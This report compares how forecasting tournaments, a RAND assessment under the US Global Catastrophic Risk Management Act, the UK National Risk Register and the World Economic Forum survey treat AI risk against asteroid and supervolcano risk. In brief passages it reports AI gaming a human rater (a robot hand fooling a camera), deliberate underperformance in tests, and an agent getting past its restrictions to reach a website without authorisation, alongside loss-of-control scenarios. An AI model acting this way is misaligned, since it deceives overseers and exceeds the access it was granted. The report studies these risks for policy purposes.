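The experts and the superforecasters were both too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

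Both groups did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. That result partly reflects the questions, because many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer the tournament's medians to any one participant's opinion, at least for short-range questions.

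The Institute had hoped that short-range results would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but so far they have not. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who were very worried about AI and people who were not also made similar forecasts on many short-range questions, so the outcomes could do little to show which group was more accurate. None of the scored questions concerned asteroids or volcanoes.

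In 2023 Alexander made a rough upward adjustment to the superforecasters' AI figure to account for how badly they had underestimated progress. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022, and the same proportional increase would take the superforecasters' figure from 2.13% to about 5%. He doubted that they would go that far, since most had already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what it would do. Their answers after the tournament support him. Even when told to assume AGI by 2070, they put extinction by 2100 at only 1%, a third of the AI experts' original estimate.

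The Institute has since set up a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its early results, but the panel answers different questions, so its forecasts do not update the tournament's extinction figures. The experts still disagree widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's uncertainty.

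The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

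## The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and its first assessment

In June 2022, senators introduced a bill to make the US government assess global catastrophic risks. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) summarises a version under which the President would have set up a committee of federal agencies to do this. Congress passed a revised version that December as part of a much larger law. The revised version gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the response to disasters such as hurricanes and floods.

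### What the law requires

The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The original bill also mentioned events that would destroy civilization, but the final text omits the word "destroy" and covers extinction in a separate definition of existential risk. The Act's definitions contain no death toll or other number.

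The Secretary must report to Congress. The first report was due by 23 December 2023 and the next is due ten years later, in December 2033. Each report must include:

- expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately;
- similar estimates for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible";
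- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones;
- an explanation of what limits the assessment and how research could help;
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years.

The words "where reasonably feasible and credible" apply only to the individual threats. On a plain reading, Congress wanted a total even if nobody could credibly estimate some of its parts.

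The Secretary and the FEMA administrator must coordinate the assessment with officials from across the government, including the heads of NASA, which tracks asteroids, and the US Geological Survey, which monitors volcanoes. No office on the list works mainly on AI. The closest are the White House science office and the Commerce Department's under secretary for standards and technology.

The Act also requires the federal government to add an annex to each of its interagency operational plans, with a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a disaster. The strategy must cover warnings, supplies of essential goods, help from allies, and what to do if much of the country's critical infrastructure fails for a long time. It must also encourage people to prepare for themselves and not rely on government relief. According to Willis and colleagues, who carried out the first assessment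 for the government, the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA must then lead an exercise to test the strategy and update it based on the results.

Unlike the report, the annexes cover "catastrophic incidents", which the Act defines by extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption. These incidents may be national in scale, so a disaster could activate an annex without being a global catastrophe. The annexes also deal with relief, not prevention, so they suit a supereruption much better than an AI system that has escaped human control.

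A June 2025 copy of the U.S. Code shows no amendments to the definitions or to the requirements for the assessment and the report.

### How "emerging technologies" became AI

The Act does not mention AI. Its six examples of global threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies".

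The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the assessment to a federally funded research centre that RAND operates. Willis and colleagues interpreted "emerging technologies" as AI and synthetic biology, which is the design of new or altered organisms. They discussed synthetic biology under pandemics and treated AI as the sixth danger, in its own chapter. Congress could also have meant other technologies, such as nanotechnology, which tied with AI for the highest extinction risk in the 2008 Oxford survey.

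The assessors also narrowed the comprehensive list of threats. They described their task as identifying scenarios, including very unlikely ones, for each of the six dangers, so they could not add a seventh. They acknowledged that other global risks could emerge at any time and said that governments should keep looking for them.

The assessment is a literature review that summarises unclassified work found by searching research databases with set keywords. RAND announced it on 31 October 2024 in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), ten months after the Act's deadline for the first report. According to its preface, the assessment is useful "in informing FEMA's response" to the Act but does not necessarily represent the department's opinion. It is therefore best read as research for the report to Congress.

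### Four kinds of consequence

Willis and colleagues considered four kinds of harm:

- **Mortality:** the number of deaths within a few years, to the nearest order of magnitude, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".
- **Ecosystem instability:** damage to the natural systems that people depend on, by severity, area and duration.
- **Societal instability:** economic losses and failures of government.
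- **Reduced human capability:** damage to people's health, their relationships or their control over their own surroundings.

They took the last category from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of what a person needs to live well. They admit it is the hardest to define, and kept the definition loose so that people with different theories could use it.

They argue that counting deaths alone was not enough, because an event that killed comparatively few people could still bring governments and civil society to a halt. This makes a large difference to AI, which can qualify under the four categories if people merely lose control of their institutions. If the threshold were based only on deaths, anyone who wanted AI on the list would have to explain how it would kill millions of people. The disadvantage is that the categories have no common unit, so the framework does not establish whether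 100 million deaths from a volcanic winter would be worse than a permanent loss of human control that killed no one.

The broad categories were also meant to accommodate ethical disagreement. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, can argue that preventing even a very unlikely extinction should come first, since perhaps 80 trillion people could still be born. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that this amounts to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Other critics say that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as invasions of privacy. Willis and colleagues wanted all of them to be able to use the assessment, so they considered harms to people alive now as well as extinction.

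The assessment also rates how well the steps from a disaster to its outcome are understood. It has high confidence that humanity would recover from events short of a catastrophe and that it could not recover from extinction. Confidence is medium in the understanding of how people recover from catastrophes, because history offers some examples, and low for the other steps, including how a catastrophe might turn into a collapse of civilization. The assessment notes that low confidence does not mean low probability. The low confidence applies to supereruptions as much as to AI, however well geologists know the eruption rate.

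### Why the assessment gives few probabilities

Congress asked for estimates of likelihood, but the assessment does not focus on them. Willis and colleagues give two reasons in a section called "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". First, the evidence is thin, because AI is new, supereruptions are rare and long past, and the processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. Second, asking experts for their judgement would probably not help with the newest risks, and the assessors would have low confidence in a probability from any source "for the foreseeable future".

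Their other reason was that analysts often multiply a risk's probability by its consequences to rank it against others. Willis and colleagues thought that ranking the six dangers by probability would hide more than it revealed, because the processes behind them and the kinds of evidence for them differ so much.

They used storylines instead, describing for each danger how a catastrophe could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. A storyline can show which steps are well understood and where someone could intervene. Planners can also test a proposed policy against several storylines without agreeing on how likely each one is.

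The argument from thin evidence works well for AI but less well for the natural hazards. The assessment gives an annual probability for a supereruption and return periods for three sizes of impactor, and its concluding chapter says the evidence on both hazards is good enough to call them very unlikely. It therefore gives numerical estimates for asteroids and volcanoes but only describes the AI risk in words. Pamlin and Armstrong had published their rough figures in 2015 to avoid this disparity.

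The AI chapter reports estimates by others. In surveys of machine learning researchers in 2016 and 2022, the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%; in a similar survey in 2019, it was 2%. None of these estimates was for a 30-year period. The chapter also cites a study in which 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. These appear to be the experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The passage omits the tournament's superforecasters, who were much less worried about AI.

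The tournament's 2050 questions cover nearly the same period as the Act, so by 2024 there were expert estimates of roughly the kind Congress wanted, at least for individual dangers. However, the assessors had reason to doubt that these estimates were good enough.

A total for all dangers would have been even harder to interpret, because the published estimates for nuclear war alone differ so widely. If the risk is constant, an estimate of 80% over a century, near the top of the range, is equivalent to

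1 − 0.2^0.3 ≈ 38%

over 30 years, compared with about 0.2% for a supereruption. Any total would have depended almost entirely on whose judgement about nuclear war, AI and the other human-made dangers the assessors chose to believe. They could still have published a range and explained what drove it. But their own list of the tasks they undertook under the Act does not include a cumulative estimate.

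In the assessment, Willis and colleagues call uncertainty "aleatory" when research could reduce it and "epistemic" when the facts are unknowable. Most writers on risk use the words roughly the other way round, with "aleatory" for pure chance and "epistemic" for gaps in knowledge. A reader who assumes the usual meanings will misunderstand the assessment's claims about the limits of research.

### The findings for AI, impacts and supervolcanoes

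The table condenses the main findings of Willis and colleagues on AI and the two natural hazards.

| | AI | Asteroid or comet impact | Supervolcano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Makes other catastrophes worse; could destabilise institutions and disempower people | Physical destruction; possible human extinction from the largest objects | Damage to the environment and ecosystems, then to society |
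| Likelihood | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | From every 100 years (30 m) to every 10 million years (3 km) | About every 15,000 years |
| Quality of evidence | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling | Geological record and observations of near-Earth objects | Clear evidence that supereruptions happen; limits on knowledge of when, where and with what global effects |
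| Change in ten years | Increasing | Constant or decreasing | Constant |

The assessors describe the risk from AI as "increasing", but they write in the same chapter that the uncertainty is too great to determine the change with any confidence. They seem to mean that the risk will probably grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used, but that nobody can estimate by how much. They expect the risk from asteroids to fall, if it changes at all, because astronomers are finding more of them and space agencies are learning to deflect them. They saw no organised international monitoring of supervolcanoes and no way to stop an eruption.

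They consider AI fundamentally different from the other five dangers because, unlike an asteroid, it has no physical effect of its own. It does harm by making other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". It could help people who want to do harm, and it could also influence an important system, such as one that advises nuclear commanders, in a way its makers did not intend.

The chapter illustrates such failures with small cases. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball and had a person reward it when it seemed to succeed. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grab. Other researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and a self-driving car's vision system no longer recognised it. These cases show that AI systems can pursue the wrong goal or be easy to fool, but not how often such a failure would lead to a catastrophe.

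If AI mainly makes other catastrophes more likely, the meaning of a separate probability for AI is unclear. A nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning could count as a nuclear catastrophe, an AI catastrophe or both, and counting it twice would inflate the total that Congress asked for. The natural hazards overlap much less, though Willis and colleagues note that the shock of a very large impact might help set off a supervolcano.

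Unlike asteroids and supervolcanoes, AI also has benefits to society that can be weighed against its risks. The assessment uses the term "net risk" for the risk that remains after accounting for benefits and precautions. AI could help develop vaccines and detect asteroids, for instance, so a policy that slowed it down would also have drawbacks.

### Evidence and geographic reach

Willis and colleagues chart the dangers by how far their effects would spread and how good the evidence about them is. They first split most of the dangers into parts. Asteroids appear as small, medium and large, with comets separate. Supervolcanoes appear once for the local effects of an eruption and once for its effects on the world's atmosphere. AI is split into its effects on existing risks and unaligned artificial general intelligence, which the chapter describes roughly as AI that can match or exceed people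 across a broad range of mental tasks.

The split is useful because one label can cover very different problems. A small asteroid would do regional damage that scientists understand well. Willis and colleagues say the government can start preparing for that now by improving asteroid defences and evacuation plans. Those evacuation plans would also help with a supereruption's local effects. A danger that is global or poorly understood needs new methods and often new institutions. Unaligned general AI is both, and experts still dispute whether, how and when it could threaten humanity. Willis and colleagues think nobody can do much more than describe scenarios for threats like this.

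The assessment positions the dangers on its chart by judgement, without calculation, and the chart leaves out likelihood. A large asteroid could do harm on the same scale as a global nuclear war, but impacts of that size are extremely rare. An official who used only the chart might give the two equal priority.

For the harder cases, the assessors recommend policies that would work tolerably well in many futures rather than a policy that would be best in one. They especially favour measures that help against several dangers, such as civil defence. Asteroid deflection is a poor investment by this standard because it does little against other dangers.

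### What people could do about each danger

The assessment also lists remedies, using M. Granger Morgan's framework for technological risks. The framework distinguishes four ways to intervene: making the event less likely, interrupting the process by which it does harm, reducing the severity of that harm, and helping people recover. The table combines the second and third.

| | AI | Asteroid or comet impact | Supervolcano |
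|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the event | Build safe and secure systems; pause development until safety protocols exist | Deflect or break up the object in space, by methods still experimental | No credible options |
| Interrupt or limit the harm | Human oversight, monitoring after release, ability to modify or withdraw a system | Public warnings, evacuation, attempts to break up the object | Warnings and evacuation; untested ideas for altering the atmosphere |
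| Respond and recover | "Not applicable" | Evacuation, planetary defence coordination, a more resilient civilization | Shared observations and warnings |

Untested ideas for supervolcanoes include catching erupted material in tents in the stratosphere. Engineers have also suggested draining heat from a volcano before it erupts. Willis and colleagues consider all known methods of preventing an eruption highly speculative. Preparation is therefore the only serious option for supervolcanoes, whereas nearly all the remedies listed for AI would be applied before a catastrophe.

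The assessment marks recovery from an AI catastrophe as "not applicable" because AI could cause one in too many undefined ways for a review of recovery to be practical. This is strange, since by the assessment's own account AI's main danger is that it makes other catastrophes worse, and the same table lists recovery measures for those, such as food stockpiles after a nuclear war and faster development of medicines in a pandemic. The assessment also says that general measures, such as making society more resilient, would help with many and possibly all of the six dangers. Recovery plans would be useless only if AI caused extinction or took control permanently. If an AI-designed virus killed 50 million people, for example, billions of survivors would need help.

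The annexes the Act requires could fill some of this gap, because they concern people's basic needs rather than the cause of the disaster. A strategy for a long power grid failure would be useful whether the cause was ash, an attack or a faulty AI system.

### How the AI findings have aged

When Willis and colleagues wrote that there was little evidence on AI risk, they were describing the literature of 2024. Their examples of advanced models included GPT-4 and PaLM. AI has improved considerably since then, and researchers have more behaviour to study, such as the deliberate underperformance in tests that Ord described. A new review would therefore find more evidence on how AI systems behave, though researchers still cannot convert test results directly into the probability of a catastrophe.

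The assessment described President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to share safety test results with the government, as a step towards safety standards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

RAND researchers have continued to work on the subject. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) used the Delphi method of repeated questioning to ask 24 US specialists in AI technology and policy which laws and policies would best reduce the chance of a catastrophe. This is a more modest use of expert judgement than Congress wanted, because people can agree that a measure would lower a risk without agreeing on how large the risk is. Romanosky and colleagues still describe the effectiveness of such measures as uncertain.

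The Act's ten-year interval between reports suits supervolcanoes, whose eruption rate will not change noticeably by 2033, but it is much too long for AI. ChatGPT was about a year old when the first report was due, and a judgement made in 2024 will be nine years old when the next report is due.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and public opinion

Willis and colleagues included the psychology of risk because public support affects what governments do. They drew on studies by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, who found that people judge technologies by dread and unfamiliarity as well as expected deaths. Dread is strongest when a danger seems uncontrollable, fatal, unfair, involuntary, growing or threatening to future generations. Unfamiliarity is greatest when a danger is new, invisible, delayed in its effects or poorly understood by science.

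An uncontrolled AI system has nearly all of these features. A supereruption would be just as uncontrollable and could kill as many people, but the danger is not growing, nobody imposes it on others, and volcanoes are familiar. Based on dread alone, one would expect people to fear an AI catastrophe more than a supereruption with the same death toll.

Willis and colleagues report that people generally see more risk in hazards they dread and believe to be well understood, and want stricter regulation of them. If so, the novelty of AI could reduce public concern even while its uncontrollability increases it.

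People also respond weakly to very large numbers. Each further increase in the number of victims has a smaller emotional effect, which Slovic calls psychic numbing. The Nobel laureate Albert Szent-Györgyi wrote that he would risk his life for one person in trouble but could talk with a smile about the destruction of great cities. This is a problem for surveys that ask about a million deaths, a billion deaths and extinction in neighbouring columns, because respondents may hardly feel the difference.

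Even people who perceive a high risk may do nothing about it because they do not trust the authorities, think someone else is responsible, or lack the money to prepare.

RAND also surveyed the public on the Act's six subjects in *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*. Other polls show how much the answers depend on the question. In Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Americans rated 15 possible global risks, including harmful consequences of AI. The questionnaire defined a global risk as one that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population (Center for the Governance of AI, *Appendix B*), which is far less severe than the tournament's threshold of the death of 10%. With this lower threshold, respondents gave high probabilities, including a mean of 56% for a failure to address climate change and 55% for a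 failure of regional or global governance (Center for the Governance of AI, *Appendix C*).

80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* discusses a poll in which 46% of respondents were concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But AI, like catastrophic pandemics, ranked below several other threats.

Far fewer people mention AI when they have no list in front of them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory in which about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI when asked to name such dangers in their own words. This does not contradict the other result, since people can be concerned about a danger without thinking of it unprompted. But the gap suggests that much of the public concern about AI in such polls appears only when the pollster brings it up. The same could be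 true of supervolcanoes, which most people rarely have reason to think about.

In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*, 81% of Americans surveyed were more concerned about threats from within the United States than from outside it. Some answers varied widely by party. The share who saw climate change as a critical threat differed by 66 percentage points between the parties, so a national average can hide two very different rankings.

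Campaigners disagree about what to do with such findings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends that they discuss everyday harms from AI, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, because public concern about these could create political demand for regulation that would also reduce the larger risks. That would depend on the regulation. A requirement to test AI systems before release could help with both everyday harms and larger risks, but a law that protects workers from automation might do nothing to stop a terrorist from designing a virus.

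## The UK National Risk Register and the World Economic Forum's risk survey

The US law requires estimates over 30 years, but two other well-known lists cover shorter periods. The British government's National Risk Register covers no more than the next five years. The World Economic Forum, the Swiss organisation that holds the annual meeting in Davos, surveys experts about the next two years and the next ten.

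The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, and is meant for emergency planners and businesses. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains that government departments and local resilience forums, which bring together an area's emergency services, councils and health providers, use the classified assessment to write response plans. A danger missing from the assessment is therefore less likely to have its own plan.

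### How officials choose and score a risk

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) includes a risk only if it could do substantial harm to the country's safety, security or critical systems at a national level, and if it is acute, meaning that it is a discrete event requiring an emergency response. Officials aim for a representative set of such emergencies rather than a complete list, so that planners who prepare for the set will be ready for the effects of many others.

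For each entry, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of the event that they consider plausible enough to plan for. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. The river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives these scales:

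| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |

A scenario's likelihood is the chance that it happens at least once in the assessment period. This period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks, because attackers' intentions and abilities change faster. Officials estimate the likelihood of an attack by weighing what hostile groups want to do, what they can do and how vulnerable their targets are.

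Both kinds of risk appear on one chart, so attacks look slightly less likely than they would if assessed over the longer period. If the threat stays constant, an attack with a 3% chance of happening in two years has about a 7% chance in five years, which is enough to move it up a band.

Impact covers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences determine the score. This allows a disaster to rank highly even if it kills few people, as do the four categories that Willis and colleagues used in the US assessment. British officials reduce everything to a single number, whereas Willis and colleagues did not.

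The impact score is of limited use for comparing global catastrophes because it stops at 5. A pandemic, a national power cut and the loss of drinking water all score 5, and the collapse of civilisation could score no higher. The scale also measures harm to the United Kingdom and its interests, not to the world. On the 2026 chart, a nuclear miscalculation between other countries has an impact of 4, lower than the failure of the water supply.

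### The volcanic eruption that Britain plans for

The register has an entry for volcanic eruptions because of Eyjafjallajökull, the Icelandic volcano whose ash grounded flights across Europe in 2010. Afterwards the government added two scenarios, one for ash and one for a large, gas-rich eruption. It ranked the gas-rich eruption among the country's three most important natural hazards.

The gas-rich scenario was based on the 1783–84 eruption of Laki in Iceland. That eruption was mainly effusive, meaning that lava flowed out instead of exploding. The danger to Britain would come from gas and particles drifting across the sea. According to the UK government's *Transport hazard summary volcanic eruptions*, an eruption of that size today would cause episodes of pollution lasting hours to weeks, affecting health across the country and disrupting aviation.

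Scientists had no long series of similar eruptions from which to derive a worst case. *UK Hazards from a Large Icelandic Effusive Eruption* (2015) explains that the project's members settled the details of the scenario through expert elicitation, the same general method that produces probabilities for AI. Unlike people estimating AI risk, the volcanologists could start from a past eruption.

By 2023 the main scenario was an eruption that sends ash into British airspace. *Volcanic eruption*, the Cabinet Office's entry in that year's register, describes severe but temporary and sporadic disruption to flights. It mentions Vesuvius and Santorini, but Icelandic volcanoes cause the most concern because they are close and so many aircraft cross the region.

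The 2026 guide identifies the entries on its chart only by number. Severe space weather (solar storms) is number 49. If the entries before it are in the same order as in 2025, volcanic eruption is number 45, with a moderate impact and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a local register from April, gives volcanic eruption the same impact and likelihood. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a moderate impact means up to 200 deaths or 400 casualties, or a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. Willis and colleagues thought a supereruption might kill hundreds of millions of people or more.

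### Why asteroids and supereruptions have no entry

The 2025 register has no entry for asteroid impacts or supereruptions. None of the additions the government announced in 2026 concerns either, and the numbering has no obvious gap for a new natural hazard. The government withholds some highly sensitive risks from the public version, so the classified assessment could contain more, although there is little obvious reason to keep asteroid risk secret.

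Their low probability is only part of the explanation. The table applies the return periods from the US assessment to a five-year period.

| Event anywhere on Earth | Chance in five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Impactor of 30 m | 4.9% | 3 |
| Impactor of 300 m | 0.005% | 1 |
| Impactor of 3 km | 0.00005% | 1 |
| Supereruption | 0.03% | 1 |

The first row overstates the danger to Britain. The country covers about 0.05% of the Earth's surface, so the chance that a 30-metre object arrives directly above it in five years is roughly 1 in 40,000. The larger events could harm Britain from much further away. A supereruption on another continent could ruin harvests in Britain and in the countries that sell it food.

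Every event in the table fits on the likelihood scale because the lowest band has no lower limit. At least a dozen entries on the 2026 chart are already in that band. A supereruption would score 1 for likelihood and presumably 5 for impact, and officials could plot it without changing their method.

The plausibility rule is a bigger obstacle. A supereruption is an extreme version of an event already on the list, and officials discard "highly unlikely" versions before scoring, without saying how unlikely that is. In the scale used by British intelligence analysts, which the 2025 register reproduces, "highly unlikely" means 5–25%. The rule cannot be using that definition, because it would exclude most of the register.

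Officials could avoid the problem by giving supereruptions a separate entry. They already split flooding into three entries, and they assess a national power cut separately from a regional one. Whether a very severe event passes the plausibility rule therefore depends partly on whether officials think of it as a separate danger or as a bad case of a familiar one.

Over a longer period, supereruptions would still rank near the bottom. The chance of one reaches about 0.2% over 30 years, the boundary between the two lowest bands, but the chances of floods and ash clouds would rise too. The period matters more for AI, because the annual risk may not be constant. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters thought that nearly all the danger of extinction from AI this century would come after 2030. A list that stops after five years would miss most of the risk they were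 worried about, whatever its definition of a plausible event.

### AI as a chronic risk

AI first appeared in the UK National Risk Register in 2023. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reports that the government described it as a strategic risk with sudden and long-term effects, such as more harmful misinformation and a less competitive economy. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers did not know what to do about it. He wanted a subcommittee of the National Security Council to monitor AI.

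AI still has no entry of its own. The government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are in the same category. Jones, by then a minister, presented the 2026 update to Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* quotes him as saying that AI gives criminals new ways to carry out cyberattacks.

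Officials once tried to fit chronic risks into the same framework as sudden ones. Under older guidance for the classified assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, they were supposed to describe the worst case for a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a set period. Modern slavery, for example, can become much more common in two years, even though it does not begin on a particular day. The government has since moved these risks into a separate process, partly to make the register easier for emergency planners to use.

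The Cabinet Office produced the *Chronic Risks Analysis* with the Government Office for Science. The UK government's official summary, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), counts 26 risks in seven themes: security, technology and cybersecurity, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. MLex's *UK data, AI, finance sectors face heightened ‘chronic risks,’ government report says* (2025) mentions AI-enabled cybercrime and the concentration of technology in a few companies among the threats it covers. Both are serious, but neither resembles the escape from human control that Ord had in mind.

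The two lists are meant to be used together. Whenever officials update the register, the department responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks could affect it. The guide's example is a cyberattack, which AI can make faster, more efficient and easier for people with little skill to carry out. AI can therefore raise another entry's score without having a score itself. This is close to the US assessment's view that AI mostly makes other dangers worse.

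In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that AI was already covered as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate register of AI risks, which includes loss of control. He gave no likelihood or impact for those scenarios, so planners cannot compare them with a flood or a pandemic.

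The word "chronic" suits some effects of AI, such as a slow loss of jobs or growing dependence on a few suppliers, much better than it suits a runaway system. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports that in 2026 an OpenAI agent got past its restrictions and gained unauthorised access to a website for Australian health statistics. An intrusion like that is a discrete event that requires a response, so it fits the government's definition of an acute risk.

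Qazinform reports the UK government's view that a serious incident involving AI agents could develop faster, and affect more people, than existing emergency arrangements can handle. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that two government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, are helping to work out how to respond to such an incident. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls the prospect of AI systems that build their own successors a "dangerous tipping point".

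The government could reasonably answer that the register already covers the consequences. If a hospital's computers fail, its staff need the same backup systems whether the attacker was a criminal or an AI agent. But to stop an AI agent, responders might need a company, possibly in another country, to shut down its own model, and the threat of prison would not deter the agent. An acute entry would give officials a reason to plan for these differences.

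### The critics and the government's replies

In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee criticised the government for neglecting unlikely events with very severe effects. At the time, the classified assessment looked only two years ahead. Officials have since extended the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards. This improves the assessment of dangers such as solar storms, but makes little difference for an event that happens once in 15,000 years.

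In its first report, in July 2024, the official inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic also objected to the government's reliance on a single worst-case scenario for each risk, and recommended examining a wider range. Before 2023 the register's pandemic scenario was a disease resembling influenza, and officials assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases that spread through the air. As a result, the government had listed a pandemic as a risk and expected it to be severe, but had prepared for influenza rather than a disease like COVID-19.

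In reply, the government says it now uses several scenarios where appropriate and updates individual risks when new evidence appears, rather than waiting for the next full review. Panels of outside experts also challenge the assessments. These changes should help with the problem the inquiry identified, but they do not remove the plausibility rule, and a panel that reviews existing entries may never discuss a danger missing from the register.

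The government also argues more broadly that no list of risks can be complete, so it prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land and the loss of essential services. It keeps national stockpiles and specialist teams that could help whatever the cause. This defence works well for AI if the harm takes the form of power cuts or failed hospital systems.

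It works less well for an impact winter or a volcanic winter. A country that loses one harvest can usually buy food abroad, but not if harvests fail in most exporting countries at the same time. The 2025 register has an entry for contaminated food but none for a worldwide shortage, so planners could prepare for every entry without considering how Britain would feed itself for several years.

There is still a case for leaving such events out, because local officials have limited time and most of them can do nothing about a supervolcano. The Cabinet Office calls the register a planning tool, not a prediction. But readers who treat it as a complete account of what could go wrong will find an ash cloud causing up to 200 deaths and may conclude that this is the worst a volcano can do.

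### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other organisations. The Forum gives respondents a list of 33 global risks, which it defines as events or conditions that could harm a significant share of the world's population, economic output or natural resources. Respondents rate the severity of each from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum ranks the risks by their average ratings.

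"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th on the two-year horizon and fifth on the ten-year horizon, the largest rise of any risk on the list. The entry covers intended and unintended harm from advances in AI to people, businesses, ecosystems and economies. This could include a system that escapes human control, unfair hiring software or the loss of office jobs. Misinformation and cyber insecurity have their own entries, so some harm from AI may be counted there instead.

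The survey groups asteroids and volcanoes with earthquakes, tsunamis and solar storms as "non-weather related natural disasters", a category that ranked outside the top ten over both periods. Most of the experts surveyed were probably thinking of earthquakes, which kill people almost every year, so the category's rank is almost no guide to how severe they think a supereruption or a large impact would be.

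The Forum's ranks cannot be converted into probabilities of catastrophe. One respondent might give AI a 6 because she is certain that it will put many people out of work, while another might give it a 6 because he thinks there is a small chance that it will kill everyone. They give the same score to harms that differ greatly in severity and likelihood. Averaging hides further disagreement. If half the respondents rate a danger 7 and half rate it 3, it gets the same score as one that everybody rates 5.

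A risk's rank also depends on the other risks in the list. Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions and trade wars, ranked first over two years but fell out of the top ten over the longer period, which allowed other risks to move up. The change from 30th to fifth shows that respondents expected AI to become more serious relative to other risks, but it does not show by how much, because neighbouring ranks may differ in severity by a large amount or by a few hundredths of a point.

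The two-year rank is also already dated, because respondents answered in 2025, before the security incidents involving AI agents that have since led the British government to work on emergency plans. Such events affect the ten-year rank less, but the survey's scale stops at 7 and has the same limitation as the register's scale of 1 to 5. A respondent who expects a deep recession and one who expects human extinction can both choose the highest number.

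## The Lancet commission on threats to health this century

The World Economic Forum's severity scores have no unit, so nobody can say how much worse a 6 is than a 5. A commission convened by the medical journal The Lancet used disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which health researchers already apply to ordinary diseases. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Someone who dies at 30 instead of 80 loses 50 healthy years, or 50 DALYs, and someone who lives for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of their health loses two.

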